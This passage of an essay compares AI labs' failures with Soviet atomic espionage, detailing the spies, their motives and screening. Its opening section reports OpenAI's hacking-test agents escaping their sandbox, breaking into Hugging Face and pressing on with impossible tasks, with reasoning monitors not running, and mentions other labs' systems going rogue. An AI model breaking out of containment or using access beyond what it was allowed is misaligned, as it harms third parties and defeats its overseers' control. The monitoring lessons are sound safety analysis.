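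A rival could learn from Google's mistake not to penalise written reasoning, and to check its own training code for the same error. This could help a lot, because a developer might otherwise not notice the mistake for a long time. But the lesson is about keeping a model's reasoning informative, so it would help a follower supervise its models more than it would make them more capable. Google also lost little by publishing it, since there was no sign that the mistake had held up its other work.

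OpenAI's failure did far more damage. In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal tests of its AI agents' hacking ability when the agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its own part five days later. OpenAI could hardly have kept the matter private, because the victim was another company.

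OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that after the break-in the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many experiments with its forthcoming model Astra. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), experts put the computing cost of the investigation alone at between $4 million and $15 million. The break-in was only partly responsible for the delays, because OpenAI had also found that Astra might itself have critical hacking abilities, which called for stricter controls in any case.

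OpenAI's two-week pause was too short to lose a lead of several months. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot was about five months behind, so two weeks was about a tenth of that gap. OpenAI also continued its other research and product work, and by November it had released an updated Astra. By contrast, the Comet was out of service for almost as long as its entire lead. Another leading company, such as Anthropic or Google, was better placed to benefit from OpenAI's delay than a distant follower was.

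The lessons may have been worth more than the delay. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) was unusually frank about what had gone wrong:

- None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the break-in. The agents rarely gave up on them, so OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken or impossible task and stopping.
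- OpenAI had software that monitored models' reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimated that its newer version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.
- One team had noticed some of the misbehaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not grasp its significance.

A rival can check for all three problems without having an accident itself. But acting on these lessons costs money, unlike skipping a dead end, which saves it. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the work being monitored. A follower that copies the safeguards needs that extra compute too, and probably has less to spare. It can move faster for a while by ignoring them, but it then risks a similar accident.

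ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that two of OpenAI's competitors, Anthropic and Meta, later admitted that their own AI systems had also gone rogue. They may have looked harder for such incidents because of what had happened at OpenAI.

How much time a follower gains from such a failure depends on how long the leader is willing to pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic once committed to pausing training of models it could not control, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's pause and argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that market pressure will help determine how long such efforts last.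 A leader with a rival close behind has the strongest reason to cut a pause short, in which case the rival can learn from the failure but gains little time.

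## What did Soviet spies obtain, and how much time did it save?

The Soviet atomic bomb project is probably the best-documented case of a follower using stolen knowledge in a race for a powerful technology. Spies sent Moscow thousands of pages of secrets from the American and British projects, and the first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a copy of an American one. Historians and project veterans still disagree about how much time the espionage saved, though most estimates fall between one and three years.

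### Early warnings

Soviet physicists started from a strong position. *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), with the Stanford historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), describes their early work. In 1939 and 1940, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton worked out the conditions for a nuclear chain reaction. Building on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published openly, they later calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of the right kind of uranium, not tons. Peierls and a colleague used the same paper to reach the same conclusion, and their memorandum led the British government to investigate. The German invasion of June 1941 halted the Soviet work before Zeldovich and Khariton could publish their result.

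In July 1941 a committee of British physicists concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible and might take two or three years to build. Soviet agents in London began reporting on the British work that autumn, and the committee's full report reached Moscow in October. Nobody there acted on it. The German army was advancing on the city, and a weapon that was years away could not help stop it. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, also thought the material from London was suspiciously good. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg 2001), a study based on Russian publications, reports that Stalin dismissed the early reports as a trick to draw scarce resources away from the war.

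The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had vanished from American, British and German journals. He inferred, without any help from spies, that these countries were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it in mid-1942. Shamberg does not think the letter was decisive, but the episode shows that a leader that stops publishing can reveal to experts in the field that it is working in secret.

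On 28 September 1942, almost a year after the British report arrived, Stalin ordered the Academy of Sciences to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. The nuclear physicist Igor Kurchatov became the project's scientific head the following February. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) lists his starting resources, including 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes and ten apartments. In April 1944 his laboratory had 74 employees, only 25 of them scientists.

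By then the spies were sending much more than such a small laboratory could use. In September 1944 Kurchatov told Beria that he had spent a month on a preliminary study of 3,000 pages of new material. He called the foreign effort the greatest concentration of scientific and engineering resources in history, and the Soviet one "completely unsatisfactory", especially in its supply of raw materials. Beria took over the project that December, but in May 1945 he and Kurchatov were still asking for only about 400 more people.

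Soviet leaders had known about the American atomic project for years, but they did not put the country's full resources behind their own until Hiroshima showed the world that the bomb worked. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin put Beria in charge of a special committee that could give orders to any ministry. In the same decree, he ordered Beria to collect more intelligence on foreign atomic work.

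### What the spies delivered

Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material, according to an estimate cited in the essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. The most valuable part concerned the plutonium bomb design that the United States tested in July 1945 and then used on Nagasaki. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, supplied a sketch of the bomb showing its components and important dimensions. A second spy also delivered the design.

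Spies also explained how to separate the isotopes of uranium, which are forms of the element that differ slightly in weight. Only uranium-235, which makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, can sustain the explosive chain reaction in a uranium bomb. It is hard to separate because it has the same chemistry as the common isotope, uranium-238. The Americans were unsure which method would work best, so they built three plants, each using a different one. Gaseous diffusion proved far better than the others, and Fuchs had worked on its theory.

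*Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the staff of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, argued that this information was very useful because the Soviet Union could avoid many of the "costly false leads" that the Americans had followed. That is plausible, but Soviet planners still worked on more than one separation method, and they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, two years after their first test. So the stolen work on isotope separation may have helped with later bombs, but it cannot have brought the first one forward by much.

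A third group of documents described plants and reactors. The Soviet Union received plant designs for the American uranium separation site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. It also received information about a Canadian reactor, and a spy whom historians have not identified provided data on plutonium.

Soviet spies also obtained a few physical samples. One spy handed over 162 micrograms of uranium-235, about the weight of a few grains of salt, and another provided part of the bomb's triggering mechanism. A laboratory could study these, but there was far too little uranium to build anything.

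### Why the plutonium design mattered so much

A nuclear reactor running on natural uranium turns a little of it into plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can extract it from the used uranium without separating isotopes.

This suited a country short of good ore. The United States and Britain had tried to control the world's high-grade uranium ore, some of which was more than half uranium. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) explains that Soviet ore was often only one or two per cent uranium. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, such ore was adequate for making plutonium, but separating enough uranium-235 for a bomb would have been slower and more expensive.

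But plutonium can't be used in the simple design of the Hiroshima bomb, which fired one piece of uranium into another. Plutonium atoms split spontaneously too often, so a plutonium bomb needs implosion, which is much more difficult. Soviet physicists did not know this. They had no plutonium to study until a cyclotron in Moscow began producing tiny traces of it in September 1944. Holloway says that Fuchs's information about the problem was "totally new to them". Fuchs also gave them the American solution.

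The stolen design therefore made the Western attempt to control uranium less effective. Soviet engineers could make plutonium from poor ore, and now they knew how to build a plutonium bomb.

In June 1946 the Soviet government ordered work on both a plutonium bomb and a uranium bomb. Holloway believes the first test would have used the simpler uranium design if enough enriched uranium had been ready in time.

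### A copy that nobody trusted

Very few people in the project saw the stolen documents. Kurchatov read them and shared some with Khariton, who became the chief designer of the bomb. Kurchatov could not tell his other colleagues where the information came from, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars. He gained a reputation for remarkable scientific intuition. Many scientists assumed that another secret Soviet group was working on the same problems. Some learned the truth only around the time the Soviet Union collapsed, more than forty years later.

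Kurchatov thought the intelligence was extremely useful. He wrote to a senior official that it let the project "bypass many very labor-intensive phases". He also feared that some of it might have been fabricated to mislead Soviet scientists. Beria shared this fear. One intelligence officer recalled that Beria suspected the enemy of trying to lure the Soviet Union into wasting huge resources.

Having two sources for the bomb design made deception less likely, because American counterintelligence would have had to plant the same false design through both spies. Soviet scientists still checked the design. Khariton and Yuri Smirnov later wrote, in a passage Shamberg quotes, that the description arrived in the second half of 1945 and took a large amount of experimental research and calculation to confirm. Secrecy added more work, because scientists who could not be told about a stolen result,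 or could not cite it, had to obtain it again themselves.

Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. In 1992 Khariton said publicly that the first Soviet bomb was a replica of the American one, and that any other choice would have been "inadmissible" at the time. A design that had already worked was also safer for the scientists. Veterans of the project told a story that Beria had drawn up a list of who would receive which medal if the test succeeded, and who would be shot or imprisoned if it failed. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but thinks the story shows how the scientists saw their situation.

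Beria distrusted his scientists to the end. After the bomb exploded on 29 August 1949, he drove over to a physicist who had attended the American tests in the Pacific in 1946 and asked him whether the explosion had looked the same.

### What spies could not supply

Kurchatov originally hoped to have a bomb in 1947. The Soviets tested one in 1949, almost four years after they received the detailed description of the American bomb. Most of the remaining work was obtaining uranium, turning it into plutonium and building the industry to do both.

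In August 1945 Soviet officials did not know where they would find enough uranium. They had hardly prospected for it at home, and the American army had removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was about to become the Soviet zone. But Khariton and another physicist had found about 100 tons hidden in a German town. According to Kurchatov, this find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Some Russian authors think the entire espionage effort saved the same amount of time. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in East Germany, which supplied much of the early project's uranium.

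The scale of the work was enormous. Holloway cites official figures for 1951 that put more than 600,000 people in the project:

- About 200,000 people mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany.
- More than 100,000 people prospected for uranium or mined it in the Soviet Union.
- More than 200,000 people worked in construction.
- About 100,000 people worked in the weapons laboratory and in the plants that enriched uranium and produced plutonium.

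Stolen documents could help the laboratories and plants, but they could do little for the miners and builders, who made up about five-sixths of the workforce. The Soviet state could supply this many workers because it controlled the whole economy, had a large arms industry left over from the war and used prisoners as forced labour. The plants still had serious problems. For example, engineers had to shut down the first reactor that made plutonium for bombs, which Holloway says caused a delay of about a year.

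The project also needed people who could understand the documents and notice when something was wrong. The Soviet Union had trained an excellent group of nuclear physicists before the war. It also took about 200 specialists from Germany. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, had produced uranium metal for the German bomb project and helped the Soviet Union produce it too. He brought tacit knowledge as well as technical data.

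After the Soviet Union collapsed, some former intelligence officers claimed that spies deserved the main credit for the Soviet bomb. Khariton and Smirnov rejected this in *The Khariton version*. They acknowledged elsewhere that intelligence had played an outstanding role, but argued that stolen materials "by themselves could produce nothing" without scientists and an industry able to use them. Both sides were defending their own professions. But Kurchatov's letter of September 1944 supports the scientists on this point, because he already had thousands of stolen pages and still could not make much progress.

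### How many years did the spies save?

The best-known estimate is from Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, which says that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. This implies that the spies saved about two or three years. Holloway's main reason is that Soviet physics and engineering were already strong. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* accepts the figure as reasonable but notes that it seems to be an informed guess rather than a calculation.

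People closer to the Soviet project have tended to give lower figures. The molecular biologist Max Perutz reported two estimates in the London Review of Books in 1987. Soviet physicists had told Peierls that Fuchs saved them one to two years, and the former head of an East German nuclear institute thought Fuchs had saved them two years.

| Who made the estimate | Time saved |
|---|---|
| Holloway | About two to three years |
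| Soviet physicists, speaking to Peierls | One to two years, thanks to Fuchs |
| The former head of an East German nuclear institute | Two years, thanks to Fuchs |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | At least 18 months, thanks to four suspected or confirmed spies |
| Kovalchuk and colleagues, of the Kurchatov Institute | About one year |
| Michael Gordin | Possibly none |

Some of these figures cover only what Fuchs supplied, while Kovalchuk and colleagues count all the intelligence. Some authors also had a reason to skew their estimates. For instance, the Kurchatov Institute grew out of Kurchatov's own laboratory, so its staff might prefer to give the scientists more of the credit.

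Gordin, the historian who studied the Soviet use of the Smyth Report, is the main sceptic. He argues in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) that Soviet scientists spent so much effort checking and adapting the stolen data that it is unclear whether they saved any time. But he grants that they "surely saved much uncertainty". The essay replies that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. This is a good reply about the design, but building a bomb also requires plutonium.

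Suppose the plutonium could not have been ready before the summer of 1949. If Soviet scientists would have needed until 1951 to design a bomb of their own, the stolen design saved two years. If they could have finished one by early 1949, it saved no time, however much work it spared them. Nobody can know how long an original design would have taken, which is a large part of why the estimates differ.

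Comparing the pace of the two projects gives a rough check on how much time the spies saved. The Americans started their first reactor in December 1942 and tested a bomb 31 months later, in July 1945. The Soviet Union started its first reactor in December 1946 and tested a bomb 32 months later. Even with the American design, Soviet scientists and engineers were no faster from reactor to bomb, which fits Gordin's view that the spies saved little time. But the Soviet Union was much poorer, had lost about 27 million people in the war and had worse uranium ore. Without the stolen information, it might have taken considerably longer.

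Gordin's point about uncertainty may also partly reconcile him with Holloway. Perutz doubted that anyone could estimate the time saved, because a single mistake can stall research for years. He blamed German physicists' failure to achieve a sustained chain reaction during the war on their wrong measurement of one important quantity. Suppose that, without spies, the Soviet project had a three-in-four chance of still finishing in 1949 and a one-in-four chance of making a mistake that delayed it by six years. The stolen information would then most likely have saved no time, but on average it would have saved a year and a half. It would also have made the date of the bomb much more predictable.

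### The American forecast

American intelligence analysts expected the Soviet bomb much later than it came. In October 1946 the office responsible for the CIA's forecasts predicted the Soviet Union would produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 its analysts thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. They repeated this on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. British intelligence came closer with a forecast of January 1951.

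US analysts expected the first Soviet bomb in 1953, four years after the actual test in 1949. Steury's detailed study of the forecasts shows that their biggest mistake concerned uranium. They relied on pre-war geological surveys and concluded that the Soviet Union had too little ore for a large programme. They thought this shortage would cancel out any benefit from espionage or captured German scientists. The four-year error therefore doesn't measure how much time the spies saved.

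The analysts also had evidence that this was wrong. In early 1947 a source at a German chemical plant reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is used to make uranium metal. The United States produced only three to five tons of calcium a year. The shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month, but the analysts trusted the geological surveys more.

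One of the analysts' calculations was nearly right. In June 1947 they assumed, as a worst case, that the Soviet project had just reached the point where the Americans started their first reactor, and that it would advance as fast as the American project had. The American project took another 31 months from that point, so they gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. But the Soviet reactor had been running since December 1946. If the analysts had known this, the same calculation would have given July 1949, a month before the Soviet test.

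The forecast is therefore better evidence of how badly the leader understood the follower than of what the spies achieved. The error still had serious consequences. American planners expected to have a monopoly on the bomb for several more years, and the Soviet test helped prompt a major review of their policy towards communist countries.

### Did an earlier bomb help start the Korean War?

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that a gain of one to three years affected the Korean War. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared US intervention. He agreed in 1950, partly because he believed that Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans. If the Soviet Union had not had the bomb until 1951 or 1952, the invasion might have come later or not at all. Norman Moss, a biographer of Fuchs, also thought that Stalin would not have encouraged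 the attack without the bomb.

This argument holds even if the spies saved no time. The stolen design could have made Stalin more willing to take risks just by making him more confident that he would soon have a bomb.

But Stalin had other reasons to change his mind about the invasion of South Korea, including the communist victory in China in 1949. He had also been willing to confront the United States without a bomb, when he blockaded West Berlin in 1948. Carnegie Quarterly reports Holloway's view that the test did not make Stalin feel secure, and that it alarmed the Americans before the Soviet Union had many weapons to defend itself. The United States also intervened in Korea despite the Soviet bomb. The bomb may have made the invasion more likely, but it is hard to say by how much.

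Fuchs's information also showed Moscow that the American arsenal was small, with nine bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and 56 in 1948. That was too few to defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union. Knowing this probably helped Stalin take a hard line in negotiations even before he had his own bomb.

The Soviet project caught up with the American one on the fission bomb but did not overtake it. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested one copy of a four-year-old American design, while the United States had spent those four years building an arsenal. Holloway estimates that as late as 1954 the Soviet stockpile was only about a tenth the size of the American one.

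## Who passed the atomic secrets on, and why were they not stopped?

Most of the people who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union were scientists, engineers and soldiers who already worked on the American, British and Canadian projects, rather than professional spies. Nearly all of them were communists. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that General Groves's security officers read the mail and listened to telephone calls at Los Alamos but caught no spies there.

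### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs did the most damage. He joined the Communist Party as a student in Germany and fled to Britain in 1933 to escape the Nazis. He began working on the British atomic project in 1941 and offered to help Soviet intelligence later that year. In the statement reproduced in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said he had at first meant only to tell the Russians that work on a bomb was under way, but when they asked for details, he agreed to supply them.

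Britain sent Fuchs to the United States with its team of scientists in late 1943. In New York he was one of three Britons with full access to the research on gaseous diffusion. He moved to Los Alamos in August 1944 and spent nearly two years there as a theoretical physicist. He then ran the theoretical physics division at Harwell, Britain's main atomic laboratory, and continued to spy until early 1949.

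In America, Fuchs gave his material to Harry Gold, a chemist who carried it to Soviet officers. In the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, Haynes, a historian of espionage, describes their first meeting. Fuchs had to carry a book and a tennis ball, while Gold wore a pair of gloves and held a third glove in his hand. Officers of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, complained that they could hardly imagine a more conspicuous signal, but nobody noticed.

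Fuchs's colleagues were astonished to learn what he had done. He wrote that he had divided his mind into two compartments, one for friendship and one for spying, and called this "controlled schizophrenia". The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy noted that he had scrupulously obeyed the formal security rules and avoided talking about politics. Security officers therefore could learn nothing useful from his good behaviour at work.

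### Venona

Investigators found Fuchs through Venona, an American codebreaking project. During the 1940s, Soviet intelligence officers in the United States exchanged coded telegrams with Moscow. The code should have been unbreakable, but the Soviet Union had reused some of the random numbers that protected it, which let American codebreakers read parts of many messages.

The telegrams usually referred to spies by code names, so investigators had to compare the details about each spy with the careers of real people. One spy had supplied information on the atomic bomb, first from New York and then from Los Alamos. Few senior scientists had worked on the right subjects in both places, and by late 1949 the evidence pointed to Fuchs.

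The British could not show this evidence in court without revealing that the Americans had broken the code, so they needed a confession. William Skardon, an interrogator from the security service MI5, told Fuchs that MI5 was certain he had spied but did not say how it knew. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Skardon also repeatedly led Fuchs to believe he could keep his job if he confessed. Fuchs denied everything in December 1949 and confessed a month later.

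His conviction rested entirely on that confession, according to The National Archives, because the investigation had produced no evidence of its own. The court sentenced him to 14 years, the maximum according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*. He served nine, then moved to East Germany and returned to work as a scientist.

### David Greenglass and the Rosenbergs

The US Army drafted David Greenglass, a machinist, and by chance sent him to Los Alamos in 1944. He worked on moulds for the shaped explosives that squeezed the plutonium. His sister Ethel had married Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who ran a network of communist engineers for the KGB. Julius guessed what Greenglass was working on. He could not go to New Mexico himself, because the army knew he was a communist, so the Rosenbergs persuaded Greenglass's wife Ruth to go and recruit her husband.

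Greenglass supplied sketches of the bomb and a list of colleagues who might also be willing to spy. But he had no scientific training and could not provide a formula describing the explosives when a Soviet officer asked for one. The KGB later offered to pay for him to study at the University of Chicago so that he could return to atomic research, but the university rejected his application.

A shortage of couriers exposed Julius Rosenberg. In 1945 the KGB told Gold to collect material from both Fuchs and Greenglass on one trip, so one courier knew two spies at the same laboratory. After Fuchs confessed, he described Gold to the FBI. Agents found a map of Santa Fe in Gold's home, and Gold confessed too. He remembered the address of the flat where he had met an army sergeant. This led the FBI to Greenglass, who named Julius.

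Gold received 30 years in prison and Greenglass 15. Prosecutors never charged Ruth, who had cooperated. Julius and Ethel denied everything, and the United States executed them on 19 June 1953. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a history from the US Department of Energy, says that Ethel knew of her husband's spying and sometimes helped, and that the authorities apparently hoped the death sentences would make the couple name other spies. The severity of the sentences had little to do with the value of the secrets, since Fuchs had passed on far more than Greenglass and the Rosenbergs.

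### Theodore Hall

Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest physicist at Los Alamos, where he worked on the plutonium bomb. In October 1944, aged 19 and on leave in New York, he went looking for a Soviet official who would accept his help, and found one after some effort.

Hall's first courier was Saville Sax, a friend from Harvard. They arranged meetings with coded references to Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass*, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. Another courier, Lona Cohen, hid Hall's papers in a box of tissues. When agents began searching passengers at the railway station, she pretended to have lost her ticket, and one of the agents handed her the box.

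Hall was a communist, but he also cited the balance of power. In 1995 he said he had thought an American monopoly on the bomb "was dangerous and should be prevented". Wellerstein is suspicious of this because it was easier to say after the Cold War than in 1944, and he thinks teenage arrogance also played a part. But KGB records, as copied by a former officer, show that Hall gave a similar reason at the time, saying that the Soviet Union needed to keep up with the work so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. He also said it was the only country that "could be trusted with such a terrible thing", so he was not neutral between the two sides.

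The codebreakers identified Hall as well, and the FBI questioned him in the early 1950s. Unlike Fuchs, he admitted nothing. Gold could not testify against him, because Hall had used different couriers. The only remaining evidence was the telegrams, which the government was unwilling to reveal in court. Hall became a biologist and died in 1999 without being charged.

The United States kept Venona secret until 1995, and by the following year it had published about 2,900 messages, according to CIA's *Venona* (1996). The messages confirmed that Julius Rosenberg had run a large network. They also showed that many spies had escaped punishment. Washington Examiner's *Outed from the Cold* says that the government never prosecuted scores of the people it had identified. Some code names have still not been matched to a person. An internal history by the NSA (1995), the American codebreaking agency,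 warned that a name in a telegram does not prove guilt. Some of the people in the messages were public figures whose loyalty nobody had questioned, and others may have been working for the FBI.

### Alan Nunn May and the spies found later

May was a British physicist and a secret communist who joined the Canadian part of the project in 1943. He knew a good deal about reactors and visited the Chicago laboratory that had helped to design the American plutonium plants. Officers of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, already knew his politics and approached him. He wrote them a report on atomic energy and gave them the tiny samples of uranium. In late 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with papers that exposed May. He received a ten-year sentence.

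Other spies avoided arrest altogether:

- George Koval, born in the United States, moved to the Soviet Union with his parents, took an engineering degree in Moscow and returned to America as a GRU agent. The US Army drafted him, knew nothing of his degree, and happened to assign him to radiation safety at Oak Ridge. The FBI learned that he was a spy only years after he had gone back to Moscow.
- Oscar Seborer, an army technician at Los Alamos, left the United States in 1951. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, show that the FBI had no idea he was a spy until a communist lawyer confided in one of its informants. The lawyer wrote that Seborer had handed over the "formula" for the bomb and then burned the paper.
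- Melita Norwood, a secretary at a British metals research association, passed on documents about its work for the atomic project. The public learned of this only in 1999, when she was 87, and Britain did not prosecute her.

A New York Times article suggested that Seborer probably knew more than the other three spies at Los Alamos. Carr (2020), the laboratory's historian, disagrees in *The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy*. The laboratory's classified records, which Carr can access, show that Seborer worked on the circuit that fired the bomb's detonators and had only a limited view of everything else.

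### Why they did it

Communist conviction was by far the most common motive. OSTI's history says that most of the spies volunteered, and that Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass did not know about each other even though they were at Los Alamos at the same time. Moscow gained sources through volunteers and family connections where ordinary recruitment failed. Haynes told the Nuclear Museum that Moscow sent its New York officers the names of leading American scientists and ordered them to make contact, but the officers recruited none of the scientists.

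The alliance with the Soviet Union also made the spying easier. The Joint Committee found signs, especially in May's case, that spies told themselves an ally deserved all possible help and that scientists should share their ideas freely.

Money mattered much less. May took $500 and Greenglass $850, though Greenglass may have wanted the money. Soviet officers pressed small sums on their sources because a spy who had taken money was easier to blackmail. Fuchs knew about this practice and told his courier that he accepted payment to prove his loyalty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests, plausibly, that few people spied for money because the penalty could be decades in prison or death, a risk a selfish person would not take.

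Family ties worked in a similar way to the payments. Fuchs's sister helped him stay in touch with Gold, and Seborer's brothers were probably part of the same small spy ring. A spy whose relatives were involved could not confess without endangering them. But family ties did not always keep spies silent, since Greenglass testified against his own sister.

Gold fits none of these patterns well. He took little money and was not especially radical. Wellerstein, drawing on a biography of Gold, describes him as desperate for approval, which his communist friends gave him. After his arrest he wanted the FBI agents to like him too, so he told them everything.

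### What the security officers were looking for

Groves's security officers worried mainly about Germany, which had its own atomic project. Haynes ranks the Soviet Union fourth among the targets of American counterintelligence at the time, behind Germany, Japan and Italy. No German or Japanese spy is known to have infiltrated the Manhattan Project, but German espionage in America was remarkably inept, so it is hard to say how much credit the officers deserve.

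Groves also wanted to hide the project from Congress, which might have cut off its enormous budget or investigated its leaders after the war, and to stop careless talk. The project's history, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), records more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorized people, but only about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Groves later told Congress that his security system had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions more than on disloyalty.

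The project was also in a hurry. "Speed of accomplishment was paramount," Groves recalled, in a passage quoted in the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Officers weighed the risk each scientist posed against what he could contribute. They had little chance to do this with Fuchs. Britain had known since 1941 that the Gestapo listed him as a communist, but it could not check a German police report during the war, and it assured the Americans that he was trustworthy. The Americans accepted this assurance without asking what it was based on.

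Responsibility was also divided. The army handled security for the project without telling the FBI, which took a couple of years to find out that the project existed. Both agencies once followed Martin Kamen, a chemist at Berkeley, to a lunch with a Soviet officer, and the two teams met in the restaurant doorway. Soviet intelligence had the same problem. The KGB spent years trying to recruit Clarence Hiskey, a chemist in New York and later Chicago, without knowing that he already worked for the GRU.

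The system did have some successes. When the FBI saw Hiskey with a GRU officer, the army called him up for military service and sent him to a remote post in Canada. Officers also broke up several attempts to get information out of Berkeley. They usually removed a suspect at once instead of gathering evidence for a trial, which stopped the leak but could punish an innocent person. Kamen lost his job over the lunch. He later said he had talked only about nuclear medicine, and nobody has shown otherwise.

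Groves's main precaution was to give employees only the information they needed for their own jobs. This kept most workers from learning anything worth stealing, but it could not stop Fuchs or Hall, whose jobs required them to know how the bomb worked. It also slowed the research. The physicist Leo Szilard, a fierce critic of the rule, told Congress that the project could have realised 18 months earlier that it was possible to produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. The Joint Committee estimated that spies saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. If Szilard was right, the rule may have delayed the Americans about as much as the spies helped their rival.

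### A few spies among 200,000 people

About 200,000 people took part in the American, British and Canadian atomic work. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* estimates that Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of the Manhattan Project's employees. When spies are that rare, most of the people flagged by screening are innocent.

Suppose there were 20 spies among 200,000 workers, and a background check that flagged 90 per cent of spies and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 18 spies and about 2,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1 per cent of those flagged would be spies. But the Joint Committee estimated that only a few hundred people could have given away the most important secrets. If three of 300 such people were spies, the same check would flag about three spies and three innocent people, and investigators could look closely at all six.

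Screening the people with the most access is therefore much more practical than screening everyone, but it still depends on a good test. The obvious test in the 1940s was communist ties, and a perfect search for these would have found Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and May. It would also have excluded J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, whose wife and brother were former communists. An army investigator recommended keeping him under close watch, but Groves ordered his clearance in July 1943 because he was "absolutely essential to the project". The KGB pursued Oppenheimer for years, but he turned down every approach that historians know of.

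Even a thorough review could miss a spy. In 1949 the head of the navy laboratory where Seborer then worked wanted to remove him as a security risk. A review board overruled the head, and nobody involved suspected that Seborer had already spied at Los Alamos. According to OSTI's history, the Manhattan Project probably could not have kept Soviet spies out, given its size and the number of communist sympathisers in America.

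### A. Q. Khan

Causes other than communism could also motivate a nuclear spy. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in 1972 with a Dutch engineering firm. The firm worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company that enriched uranium in centrifuges, machines that separate isotopes by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister and offered his services. He went home at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of companies that made the parts.

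*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* calls Khan the most significant nuclear spy outside the Manhattan Project and attributes his actions to Pakistani nationalism. His theft was more useful because, unlike Fuchs, he ran the enrichment programme that used the stolen designs, so he could explain them and correct mistakes. His list of suppliers also helped Pakistan buy many components that it could not yet make. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. A Dutch court had sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

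Khan and his associates later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. He admitted on television in 2004 that he had passed on nuclear technology, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. A leader that loses a secret to one follower can't control who gets it next. Urenco had lost its designs to one country, and at least three more eventually obtained the technology.

### Qian Xuesen

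The United States once helped a follower by being too suspicious. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, co-founded the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the American military on rockets during the Second World War. In 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance because it believed he had been a communist. He also came under suspicion of spying, but nobody ever proved it. Officials detained him, restricted his movements for five years and deported him to China in 1955.

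Qian then led the development of China's missiles. China had Soviet help in the early years and might have built them without him, but it gained an experienced leader who knew how a successful rocket programme worked. Stolen documents do not contain this kind of tacit knowledge, and China gained it without espionage because the United States sent Qian there.

### Could AI staff have similar motives?

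*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that some of these motives could recur at AI companies, though in different proportions. Few people now feel the loyalty to a foreign ideology that Fuchs felt, but nationalism is still common. An employee might think it both patriotic and profitable to help a company in their home country. A government could also put pressure on its citizens abroad, including people who would never have chosen to spy.

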